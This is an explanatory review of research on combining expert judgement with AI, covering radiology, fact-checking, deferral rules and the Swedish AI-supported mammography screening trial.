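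If active learning selects cases just because the model's predicted probability is close to 50%, it may use the labelling budget on the least reliable labels, because these may be the cases on which experts disagree most. When several radiologists have split evenly on a scan, another opinion is unlikely to settle it, and a follow-up scan or a test result would be more informative.

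## When an expert advised by an algorithm beats both alone

Once a model is finished, experts mostly use it as an adviser. For example, a radiologist reads a scan, sees the algorithm's answer and makes the decision. Researchers can test for augmentation, where the algorithm improves the radiologist's accuracy, by comparing that accuracy with and without the algorithm. To test for complementarity, where the pair beats both the radiologist and the algorithm alone, they also need to measure the algorithm's accuracy on its own.

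### How much a pair can gain

Suppose an expert and an algorithm answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. Each gets 80 right, and their mistakes are unrelated:

| | Algorithm right | Algorithm wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert right | 64 | 16 |
| Expert wrong | 16 | 4 |

Suppose an expert and an algorithm are each right in 80 of 100 cases, and at least one of them is right in 96. The pair can then reach at most 96% accuracy without rejecting an answer they share. If they made exactly the same mistakes, they would never disagree and the limit would be 80%, while it would be 100% if they were never both wrong on the same case. Individual accuracy is 80% in all three scenarios, so it doesn't show how much a pair could gain.

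To reach 96%, the pair would have to choose the right answer in all 32 disagreements. Tossing a coin would settle half of them correctly, bringing the pair back to 80%.

Agreement is more informative, because when the two give the same answer, they are right in 64 of 68 cases, or 94%. Bayes' rule gives the same figure. An answer that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, and the odds for two independent answers multiply to 16 to 1. But if the algorithm used the same information as the expert in the same way, the chance of being right stays at 80% when they agree. An expert who sees only that the answers match can't tell which figure applies.

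### Conditions for beating both

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove when a pair beats both its members. An expert answers, sees the algorithm's answer and then makes a final decision. When the two disagree, the expert either switches to the algorithm's answer or refuses it. A switch or refusal is good if the final answer is right and bad if it is wrong. As long as the expert never abandons an answer that the algorithm shares,

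$$\text{pair} - \text{algorithm} = \text{good refusals} - \text{bad refusals}$$

$$\text{pair} - \text{expert} = \text{good switches} - \text{bad switches}$$

where the left side is a difference in accuracy and the right side counts switches and refusals as shares of all cases. The pair beats both parties exactly when good refusals outnumber bad ones and good switches outnumber bad ones.

In the example above, suppose the expert switches to the algorithm's answer in 8 of the 16 cases where only the algorithm is right, and in 4 of the 16 where only the expert is right. The expert then makes 8 good switches, 4 bad ones, 12 good refusals and 8 bad ones, and the pair gets 84 cases right. The pair does better than either the expert or the algorithm alone, even though the expert ignores half of the good advice. This is much harder when the algorithm is clearly better than the expert, because the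 expert then has more chances to refuse good advice than bad advice.

Campagner and colleagues counted how often clinicians in seven clinical studies switched to the AI's answer and how often they refused to. The last two columns of the table cover only cases where the AI contradicted the clinician and one of them was right.

| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Clinician with AI | Correct advice taken | Wrong advice taken |
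|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 9% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 14% |
| Bleeding risk in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 15% |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 15% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 22% |
| Growths in the colon | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 36% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 10% |

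In the last three studies, clinicians advised by the AI did better than either clinicians or the AI alone. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, who would have done better on average by always accepting its answer. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI makes people over-reliant and so less likely to correct it. But their counts point to under-reliance, because clinicians in those four studies rejected most of the correct advice and rarely gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

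Over-reliance was worst in the study of colon growths, where endoscopists dropped 36% of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them. They still gained overall because they also accepted 77% of the correct advice. A greater willingness to take advice tends to raise both figures, whereas judging its quality well lowers the first and raises the second. The clinicians reading spinal X-rays seem to have judged the advice very well, but their study included only 97 disagreements.

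Some of the gains may come from looking at a case twice. The endoscopists had 359 more correct answers in their final round than in their first, and 72 of these came from cases where the AI had agreed with the first answer. Also, in five of the seven studies the researchers simulated the AI, so its mistakes may not resemble those of a real system.

Byun and Wilder studied an expert deciding whether to use a new AI without knowing how accurate it is. If the expert knew exactly how the AI's predictions related to the truth, any new information in them would help. Without that knowledge, the expert can be certain of a benefit if the AI's predictions have at least some minimum link to the truth and its errors don't tend to go in the same direction as the expert's.

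If the errors tend to go in the same direction, the AI is a safe choice only when the shared error is small compared with the AI's minimum link to the truth. This limit is stricter for better experts. For example, if random error makes up 20% of the variation in an expert's forecasts, the shared error must be less than a fifth of that minimum link.

Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and GPT-5 models had a correlation of 0.96 on general forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of social science experiments. Some correlation is unavoidable for yes-or-no events, because everyone errs in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

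Telling the model to argue against the obvious answer changed the correlation from 0.22 to −0.34. The model's own predictions got worse, with average squared error rising from 0.029 to 0.035, but combining them with the human forecasts reduced the human error by about 6%, up from about 3%. A less accurate model can therefore improve human forecasts more, though this was the only one of 12 attempts in which a new prompt made the correlation negative.

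### Results across hundreds of experiments

The best-known synthesis of these experiments, published by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone in 2024, combined 370 results from 74 studies, mostly of AI that classifies or predicts. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), the same researchers combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or other content.

Experiments measure performance in different units, such as minutes, grades or percentages of correct diagnoses. To compare them, the researchers converted each result to Hedges' $g$:

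$$g = J \times \frac{\text{average of one group} - \text{average of the other}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The standard deviation measures how much results vary within a group, and $J$ is a small correction for experiments with few participants. With 20 people in each group, $J$ is about 0.98. If people working alone average 70 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, $g = 0.5$ means people with AI average about 75.

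| Comparison | 2024 synthesis | 2026 synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On the example test, the 2026 figures would mean that people score about five points higher with AI than alone, but three or four points lower than whichever of the two does better alone. Both differences are statistically significant, but they come from different sets of experiments, because only 171 of the 1,955 allow the second comparison. More than 90% of the evidence therefore can't show whether keeping the person involved improved the result.

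Comparing a human-AI pair with whichever of the two scored higher alone is slightly biased against the pair, because the higher score is often partly due to luck. If the person and the AI are equally good, and chance typically shifts each one's average by 0.1 standard deviations, the higher score will overstate true ability by about 0.06 on average, which is far too little to explain −0.35.

The experiments' results also varied widely, and Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the variation reflects real differences rather than chance. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular hospital or mine. The 2026 synthesis excluded simple predictive models, so mineral maps and risk scores are more like the systems in the 2024 synthesis.

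The finding most relevant to splitting work between experts and algorithms is that human-AI pairs compared more favourably with people alone ($p = 0.005$) and with the better of the two working alone ($p = 0.031$) when people and AI handled different subtasks. This is encouraging but exploratory, because Vaccaro and colleagues examined many features of the experiments and some would probably look important by chance. Researchers may also choose to divide tasks that are easy to divide. An experiment that randomly assigned people to split a task or to share all of it would provide much stronger evidence.

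AI agents did nearly all the work on the 2026 synthesis, from finding papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability.

### Double counting in radiology

The gap between what pairs could achieve and what they do achieve is clearest in a large experiment with radiologists. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professionals diagnose chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The radiologists worked under four conditions:

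- the X-ray alone;
- the X-ray and the AI's probabilities;
- the X-ray and the patient's clinical history, such as laboratory results and the referring doctor's notes;
- all of these together.

Some radiologists read the same patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings to forget their earlier answers. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and was not given clinical histories. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored every answer against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

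The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given one patient with a condition and one without, it rated the condition more likely in the sick patient 85% of the time. A formula combining the AI's probability with the radiologist's did so 88% of the time, so the radiologists had information the AI lacked.

The experts didn't achieve this gain. When they could see the AI's probabilities, their own estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy did not improve significantly. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their error by 4%. The AI's predictions helped when they put the probability of a condition near zero and did harm when they gave an intermediate probability, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

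Someone who combined the evidence correctly would never do worse, on average, for having more of it. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists updated their beliefs:

$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b \times \text{AI's evidence} + d \times \log(\text{own odds})$$

Correct reasoning would give $b = d = 1$, with "AI's evidence" meaning only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own information. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, about 0.26, compared with about 0.88 for themselves. They also treated the AI's evidence as entirely independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

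Giving the AI too little weight can't explain the harm. A radiologist who made only that mistake would adjust their assessment in the right direction but not far enough, so any change in diagnosis would be an improvement.

Double counting can explain it. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a shadow on the X-ray leads a radiologist to estimate a 30% chance. The AI's estimate is also 30% and is based only on the same shadow, so the right estimate is still 30%. A radiologist who treats the AI's figure as new evidence will raise the estimate to 62%. Even one who gives it only a quarter of the weight that new evidence would deserve will reach about 38%. The radiologists in the experiment made this kind of mistake. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, although correct reasoning would have lowered them.

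This is good evidence for double counting, but it is indirect, because nobody can observe which features of an X-ray a radiologist has already taken into account. Agarwal and colleagues ruled out one alternative, that radiologists only ever raise their estimates because they fear missing a disease. Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. The effect also varied widely around the average, and 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI. The researchers conclude that most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's answer.

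### When the AI repeats what the expert knows

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues at MIT (2026) study in theory how much damage double counting can do. They express the benefit of advice as the value of its new information minus the loss from using it badly, so advice does harm when the loss is larger.

In November 2026, Kong, Lyu and colleagues extended their earlier work in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, which treats evidence as a collection of separate cues. Overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the expert already has. The table applies their formulas to an expert who is right 80% of the time when working alone, trusts the AI fully and doesn't notice any overlap.

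| Overlap | Pair does worse than the expert alone | Pair beats both | AI alone does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Never | AI up to 90% accurate | AI more than 90% accurate |
| 50% | Never | AI up to 86% accurate | AI more than 86% accurate |
| 90% | AI less than 77% accurate | AI 77–81% accurate | AI more than 81% accurate |

When the expert and the AI know mostly different things, the pair does better than either alone across a wide range of AI accuracy, even though the expert reasons badly, but that range almost disappears when their knowledge overlaps by 90%. An AI that learns what experts tend to miss would therefore help them more than an equally accurate one that learns what they already know.

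The harm in this model is fairly small, because hearing the same evidence twice usually makes people surer of an answer without changing it. At 90% overlap, the worst possible AI is right about 67% of the time and reduces the expert's accuracy from 80% to 79%.

Double counting is more dangerous when a decision depends on passing a threshold, as it often does in medicine. Suppose one patient in 100 has a disease, and a doctor should treat anyone with at least a 40% chance of having it. The doctor's examination multiplies the odds by ten, which raises the chance to about 9%. An AI's analysis of the patient's records also multiplies the odds by ten. If the two are independent, the chance is about 50% and the doctor should treat the patient, though neither alone would have justified it. But if the AI relied on the same findings as the doctor, the chance is still 9%. A doctor who counts those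 findings twice will treat all such patients, even though more than nine in ten of them are healthy.

In the model, when overlap is high and people ignore the overlap, more capable AI does more damage only while the AI is quite weak. At 90% overlap, accuracy falls as the AI improves until the AI is right about 67% of the time, and rises after that. The MIT press release, WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, suggests the same effect without limiting it to weak AI.

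Some distrust can be useful. If the expert at 90% overlap gives the AI half the usual weight, the AI does harm only when it is less than 74% accurate, instead of 77%. But a distrustful expert makes poorer use of a strong AI. At 50% overlap, halving the weight lowers the accuracy above which the AI alone does best from 86% to 84%.

Kong and colleagues tested the model on existing data in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions about mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers answered alone, then saw a chatbot's response and could change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. Workers with GPT-4o reached 85%, but GPT-4o alone scored 88%. Workers with Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker model, did about as well as that chatbot did alone.

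The workers gave the AI only about a quarter of the proper weight, close to the figure for the radiologists. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between the worker's answer and the AI's when they differed. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in 92% of these cases, while the workers chose it in 70%, and the rule raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. With the weaker model, the rule did worse than the workers, probably because the workers could read the AI's reasoning and notice when it was poor.

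These data provide strong evidence of undue distrust but very little evidence about double counting. The workers already had only about 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of Llama's, so there was little to count twice. The radiology experiment is a better test of double counting because the radiologists and the AI worked from the same image.

### Feedback and explanations

People in experiments may use advice badly because they never find out whether it was good. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 studies in the 2024 synthesis and found that only ten gave participants outcome feedback (the right answer after each case). In a typical study, people made about 30 decisions in one session, without practice.

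| Studies | Number of results | $g$ against the better party |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 272 | −0.17 |
| With feedback | 98 | 0.12 |
| With AI explanations but no feedback | 148 | −0.31 |
| With AI explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 |

The evidence for an overall difference between studies with and without feedback is tentative, and the difference could be zero. The difference is larger and better supported in studies where the AI explained its answers. This may be because an explanation can make wrong advice as persuasive as right advice, unless people learn which kinds of explanation tend to accompany mistakes. An endoscopist told that the AI flagged a growth for its texture can use that explanation only after seeing how often the AI is wrong when it cites texture.

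None of the 74 studies randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so the studies that gave feedback may differ from the rest in other ways. The most favourable figure also comes from only 24 results. However, the direction of the effect stayed the same when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies, one at a time. In three studies with detailed records, they found that people learned to follow the better-performing AI over time, but only when the task contained usable signs of when to trust it.

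If feedback is the remedy, the average results understate how well experts perform with algorithmic advice in jobs that provide feedback, such as hurricane forecasting. The results may be about right for geologists and many radiologists.

### Combining independent answers

Another way to avoid misused advice is to keep the AI's answer hidden from the people making the judgement. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which a person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person who hasn't seen either answer breaks the tie. This goes further than asking experts to record an opinion before they see the AI's, because neither person ever sees the AI's answer.

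If all three make unrelated mistakes, the tree's accuracy is

$$h a + h^2(1-a) + (1-h)\,a\,h$$

where $h$ is each person's accuracy and $a$ is the AI's. The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the person is right and the second person agrees, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees. If everyone is right 80% of the time, this gives about 90%, the same as a majority vote of three such experts. In the earlier table of 100 cases, the tie-breaker settles about 26 of the 32 disagreements correctly, whereas a coin would settle 16.

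Berger and colleagues compared the tree with ordinary AI advice on ten datasets, including ones on skin cancer, colonoscopy, fake videos and predictions of rearrest. The tree was more accurate on all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. When the AI advice also included explanations, the tree did better in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three.

Most of the advantage came from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong. People who received the AI's answer as advice switched to it in only 34% of these cases, but tie-breakers independently chose it in 71%. The tree was worse at catching the AI's mistakes. When the AI wrongly contradicted them, advised people kept their correct answer 80% of the time, whereas tie-breakers sided with the first person only 47% of the time. The tree still did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

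The 47% figure also shows that the mistakes were related. When the AI got a case wrong, the second person often made the same mistake, probably because the case was hard for everyone. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) likewise found that the success of combining independent answers seems to depend on people and AI making uncorrelated decisions. Hiding the AI's answer from people keeps it from influencing them, but both can still be misled by the same feature of a case, such as a shadow on an X-ray.

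The comparison favors the tree, which used a second person in 22–49% of cases, while the advised person worked alone. A fairer test would give both methods the same amount of expert time. Berger and colleagues also built the trees from answers that people had already given, so these tests did not measure how tie-breakers behave when they know that the first person and the AI disagreed.

The tree doesn't guarantee complementarity either. If mistakes are unrelated, it beats the AI only when two people who agree are more reliable than the AI. When two people who are each right 80% of the time agree, the odds that they are right are 16 to 1, so the tree would beat any AI that is less than 94% accurate. If each is right 70% of the time, the limit falls to about 84%. In one data set, people could barely tell fake hotel reviews from real ones and were right 51% of the time, while the AI was right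 87% of the time. The formula puts the tree's accuracy there at about 70%, so using the AI alone would be better.

An accurate tie-breaker makes a large difference. For the least accurate third of participants, a tree with a tie-breaker from the most accurate third was 17 percentage points more accurate than AI advice. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors read every scan and ask a senior colleague only when they disagree with the algorithm. A formula that weighs each party's confidence could do better, but someone has to fit it to past cases with known answers. The tree doesn't need such cases, so it is practical for an exploration company with few drilling results, as long as the second geologist doesn't see the first one's map.

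## Deciding which cases go to the algorithm and which to the expert

An allocation rule sends each case to the algorithm, to the expert or to both. This differs from algorithmic advice, where an expert still looks at every case and makes the decision. For example, a hospital could let software clear the mammograms it rates as least suspicious and have radiologists read the rest. This saves the radiologists time and stops them from overriding correct answers on the cleared scans, but nobody checks those scans for the software's mistakes. The hospital can combine allocation with advice by showing radiologists the software's answers on the remaining scans.

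### When to automate a case

Two researchers from the experiment in which radiologists counted the same evidence twice later helped develop a general rule for allocating cases. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) compares two numbers for each case.

Let $x$ be the AI's calibrated probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. If the AI decides, it gives the more likely answer and is right with probability $\max(x, 1-x)$. Let $V(x)$ be the expert's accuracy on cases where the expert sees that the AI's probability is $x$. The rule is to automate the case when

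$$\max(x, 1-x) > V(x)$$

and otherwise to give it to the expert. The values of $V$ in this example are invented:

| AI's probability, $x$ | Accuracy if the AI decides | Accuracy if the expert decides, $V(x)$ | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% | 90% | AI |
| 0.60 | 60% | 72% | Expert |

If the cases were split evenly between the two kinds, the AI alone would be right 77.5% of the time and the advised expert 81%. Assigning cases by the rule would raise accuracy to 83.5%.

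When the AI's confidence is 95%, the expert gets only 90% of cases right, but would get 95% right by copying the AI. An expert who used the AI's answer perfectly would do at least that well, so the rule automates a case only if experts override the AI too often. With a perfectly rational expert, automation could save time but could not improve accuracy.

The rule treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which is wrong for many medical decisions. Suppose a scan has a 5% chance of showing cancer, and missing a cancer is 50 times as harmful as an unnecessary follow-up. Clearing the scan would be right 95% of the time, but its expected harm would be 2.5 (0.05 × 50), compared with 0.95 (0.95 × 1) for calling the patient back. Agarwal and colleagues note that $V$ can measure something other than accuracy, so a hospital could compare expected harm instead.

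To estimate $V$, a hospital can show experts the AI's probability on a sample of cases and check their answers. It can then predict how policies it has never tried would perform, assuming that the experts' accuracy depends only on the probability they are given. Being told "70%" must have the same effect whether the AI gives 70% for every case in a group or the group mixes cases at 50% and 90%.

This requires many cases with confirmed answers. With 150 cases near $x = 0.95$, a measured accuracy of 90% would still have a margin of error of about five percentage points, as large as the difference between the expert and the AI in the example. A hospital may have that many cases, but an exploration company with ten drill holes does not.

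### Testing the rule on fact-checkers

In July 2024, Agarwal and colleagues asked 1,501 people recruited online to each judge whether 30 statements from a Wikipedia-based database were true. The participants saw GPT-4o's calibrated probability that each statement was true. They could search the web, which GPT-4o could not, and they earned a bonus for each correct answer.

The participants were right 73.5% of the time and GPT-4o alone 73.3%, but the participants and GPT-4o did well on different statements. When GPT-4o gave a probability of 50%, the participants were right 62% of the time. When it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, they would have been right more often if they had accepted its answer.

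The researchers used these results to predict the accuracy of five policies, and tested them on new participants in September. "Confident" cases are those the rule automates.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels of probability | 73.2% | 72.5% |
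| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without seeing its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |

All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The largest error was for people working without the AI, probably because statements that were easy for GPT-4o were also slightly easier for people. This slightly violates the assumption behind the predictions.

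Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability on the others added only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. A probability near 50% gives people little information. A formula that combined the AI's probability with people's own estimates on every statement reached 75.3%, barely more than the simple split.

Allocation improved accuracy only modestly too, by 1.6 points over GPT-4o alone and 2.6 points over people who saw its probability on every statement. The time saving was much larger. People who decided everything with the AI's help spent about 45 seconds per statement. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, the average fell to 20 seconds if people saw its probability on the rest, and to 16 seconds if they didn't.

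The participants were not specialists, which probably affected how they used the AI as well as how accurate they were. They used it poorly mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The radiologists in the earlier experiment gave about the right weight to their own judgement but too little to the AI. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice. A hospital therefore can't take $V$ from a study of online workers and has to measure it for its own radiologists.

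The estimate also depends on which AI model is used. The researchers calculated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o and could search the web. They combined the new model's probabilities with their 2024 estimate of $V$ rather than running the experiment again.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
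| Best division of cases | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that go to people under the best division | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With the newer model, dividing the cases barely beats full automation. People would still judge about one statement in seven, but on most of those they are only slightly better than the AI. Sol's true accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%, because the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 apparent errors that the researchers checked.

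This warning applies to any job in which the expert and the AI can look up the same facts. It applies less to a geologist who has read old paper reports that nobody has digitised, because the AI can't make up for not having read them just by reasoning better.

### Learning to defer

The $V(x)$ rule treats all cases with the same AI probability alike, although an expert may be much better at some of them than others. "Learning to defer" tries to use this difference. A data scientist trains a model either to answer a case or to pass it to the expert, and the aim is to make as few mistakes as possible overall, whoever makes them:

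$$\text{loss} = \text{model's errors on cases it answers} + \text{expert's errors on deferred cases} + c \times \text{number of deferred cases}$$

Here $c$ is the penalty for using the expert's time, measured in errors. If $c = 0.1$, deferring a case is worthwhile only if the expert is at least 10 percentage points more likely to be right than the model.

Suppose there are 100 samples of each of two kinds of rock, and a model is right on 70% of each kind and gives every answer a probability of 70%. A geologist is right on 90% of the first kind and 55% of the second. A rule based on the model's confidence can't separate the two kinds. Sending all 200 samples to the geologist would produce 145 right answers, and sending none would produce 140. A model that has learned the geologist's strengths would send the geologist only the first kind, which would produce 160 right answers in total. These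 totals don't account for the geologist's time.

Training on the combined loss can also change what the model learns. The model no longer needs to be good at samples the geologist will handle, so a small model can specialize in the others. It may then do worse alone but better when paired with the geologist.

The training data must include both the expert's answer and the correct answer for each case. A hospital may have both in its archives, because radiologists wrote reports on old scans and later biopsies settled some of the diagnoses. An exploration company would need geologists' predictions for many sites that it later drilled. The expert answers should come from the people who will receive the deferred cases. If an experienced radiologist retires and a trainee takes over, the model will keep sending the trainee the cases that suited the experienced radiologist.

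Even with the same people, past answers can be a poor guide to future accuracy, because people behave differently once they see the AI's output. Agarwal and colleagues looked at statements that GPT-4o rated as probably false. People were right about these 61% of the time without the AI, and 73% of the time when they saw GPT-4o's estimate that such statements had a 24% chance of being true. A rule for assigning cases that was trained only on the unaided answers would underestimate how accurate people are when they see the AI's output.

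In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) write that much of the research on deferral used fairly weak AI and narrow prediction tasks. Their examples include a 2020 method by Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag and 2025 work by Min Hun Lee and Martyn Zhe Yu Tok on delegating uncertain tasks.

Shi, Christ and colleagues ran a newer test in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026). They trained small add-on models to predict, from the question alone, whether to use a person's answer or the AI's. The training data recorded whether the person and the AI had each been right on the same questions. Accuracy improved on some sets of questions but not others, and no method consistently beat whichever was more accurate, the people or the AI. The AI was a small open model and the people were online workers, so deferral to specialists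 could still work better.

### Mistakes made with high confidence

The simplest allocation rule sends a case to a person when the AI's confidence is low, and it needs no record of the expert's strengths. Xu et al. and Shi et al. both tested versions of this rule on questions about subjects such as factual accuracy and deception by AI systems. The AI and a small group of people answered separately, and the group's majority view was used as the human answer.

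| | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| AI alone | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| People right and AI wrong | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Always choosing the right answer when either has it | About 78% | 78.0% |
| Effect of confidence rules, compared with the better of the two alone | +0.4 points | −0.3 points |

In both studies, a perfect rule could have raised accuracy by roughly nine to thirteen points, but the actual rules achieved almost none of this. Xu and colleagues' figure is for their best rule, and their study was too small to distinguish a gain of 0.4 points from chance. Shi and colleagues' figure is an average over 260 set-ups, and it overstates the gain because they picked the best rule for each set-up after seeing the test results.

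Low confidence is a poor guide to where people can help, because an AI makes many of its mistakes with high confidence, even if it is calibrated. Suppose it answers 800 questions with 90% confidence and 200 with 60% confidence. It will get about 80 wrong in each group. Sending the 200 uncertain questions to an expert can fix at most half of the 160 mistakes. If the expert is right 85% of the time, having them answer the other 800 as well would replace the AI's 80 mistakes with about 120 of their own.

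To do better, the rule needs a way to identify which confident answers are wrong. On the deception questions in Xu and colleagues' study, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Shi and colleagues found that better calibration didn't necessarily improve discrimination.

The content of a case may be a better guide to who should handle it. In Xu and colleagues' deception questions, people were good at detecting manipulation and behaviour that resembled everyday fraud, while the AI was better at detecting technical threats. Shi and colleagues tried a rule that used such patterns to choose between the person's answer and the AI's. Compared with a rule based on how consistently the AI answered, it found more cases where people could correct the AI, but it also replaced more of the AI's correct answers.

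Showing people the AI's suggestions may stop them from correcting some of the mistakes that allocation is meant to send them. In Shi and colleagues' study, people working alone were right on 36.7% of the questions that Claude Sonnet got wrong, compared with 20.6% for people who saw three of its candidate answers. The study did not randomly assign people, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. But the fact-checkers gained almost nothing from seeing the AI's output on uncertain cases, so hiding it on deferred cases seems a reasonable default.

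Neither study used specialists. Xu and colleagues expect that experts could change the results, especially on graduate-level science questions. A specialist would probably correct more of the AI's mistakes, but the rule would still have to identify those mistakes.

### The Swedish mammography trial

A trial tested a cautious form of allocation in Sweden's national screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to one in which software helped decide how many radiologists would read the scan.

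*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. A radiologist therefore read every scan, and radiologists made every decision to call a woman back for more tests.

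The software also advised the radiologists. They could see the score from the start, and for scans that scored 8 or more they could also display marks on suspicious areas. They were told to read the scan before turning on the marks. The researchers wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. Knowing that cancer is rare among low-scoring scans and more common among high-scoring ones should help them raise fewer false alarms on the former and miss fewer cancers on the latter.

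Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

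| Result | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |

In the trial, radiologists did 44% fewer readings, found 29% more cancers and raised almost the same number of false alarms. The trial measured readings rather than minutes, so the time saved may be more or less than 44%.

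The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but this could easily be chance ($p = 0.41$). The study was designed to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher than the standard rate, and it did. There were also fewer large, invasive and aggressive interval cancers in the AI group, but these comparisons were only descriptive.

The increase from 73.8% to 80.5% is statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. The share is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so for the AI group it is 338 ÷ (338 + 82). The AI group had 420 cancers and the standard group 355. Because women were assigned to the groups at random, the actual number of cancers in each should have been about equal. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 may be cancers that would have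 appeared more than two years later, and finding those early could save lives. Others may never have caused harm, and some of the difference may be due to chance.

The types of cancer give mixed evidence about whether the extra detections mattered. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in the lowest grade of the most common non-invasive cancer. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of the least aggressive grade. Results from the next screening round would help to show how many of the extra cancers mattered.

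The trial also can't separate the effects of allocation from those of advice. Readings fell because of allocation, which gave more than 90% of scans one reader instead of two. The scores and marks probably caused the rise in detection, since removing a reader is unlikely to find more cancers. A third group with the same advice and two readers for every scan would have shown how many more cancers, if any, a second reader would have caught. The trial also can't test complementarity, because no group had the AI decide alone. It is strong evidence that the whole procedure finds more cancers than standard screening, with far fewer readings.

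The radiologists were clearly useful for the scans the software scored highest. The software marked about 1% of scans as extra high risk, and radiologists were instructed to call these women back for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They called back only 38.9% of them. Automatically calling back every woman with a score of 10 would have more than tripled the number of callbacks.

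It is less clear whether a radiologist needs to read the lowest-scoring scans. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which the AI alone found 98% as many cancers as the usual two readers, a difference that could be due to chance. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations, which estimated that sending only high-risk scans to a radiologist could cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

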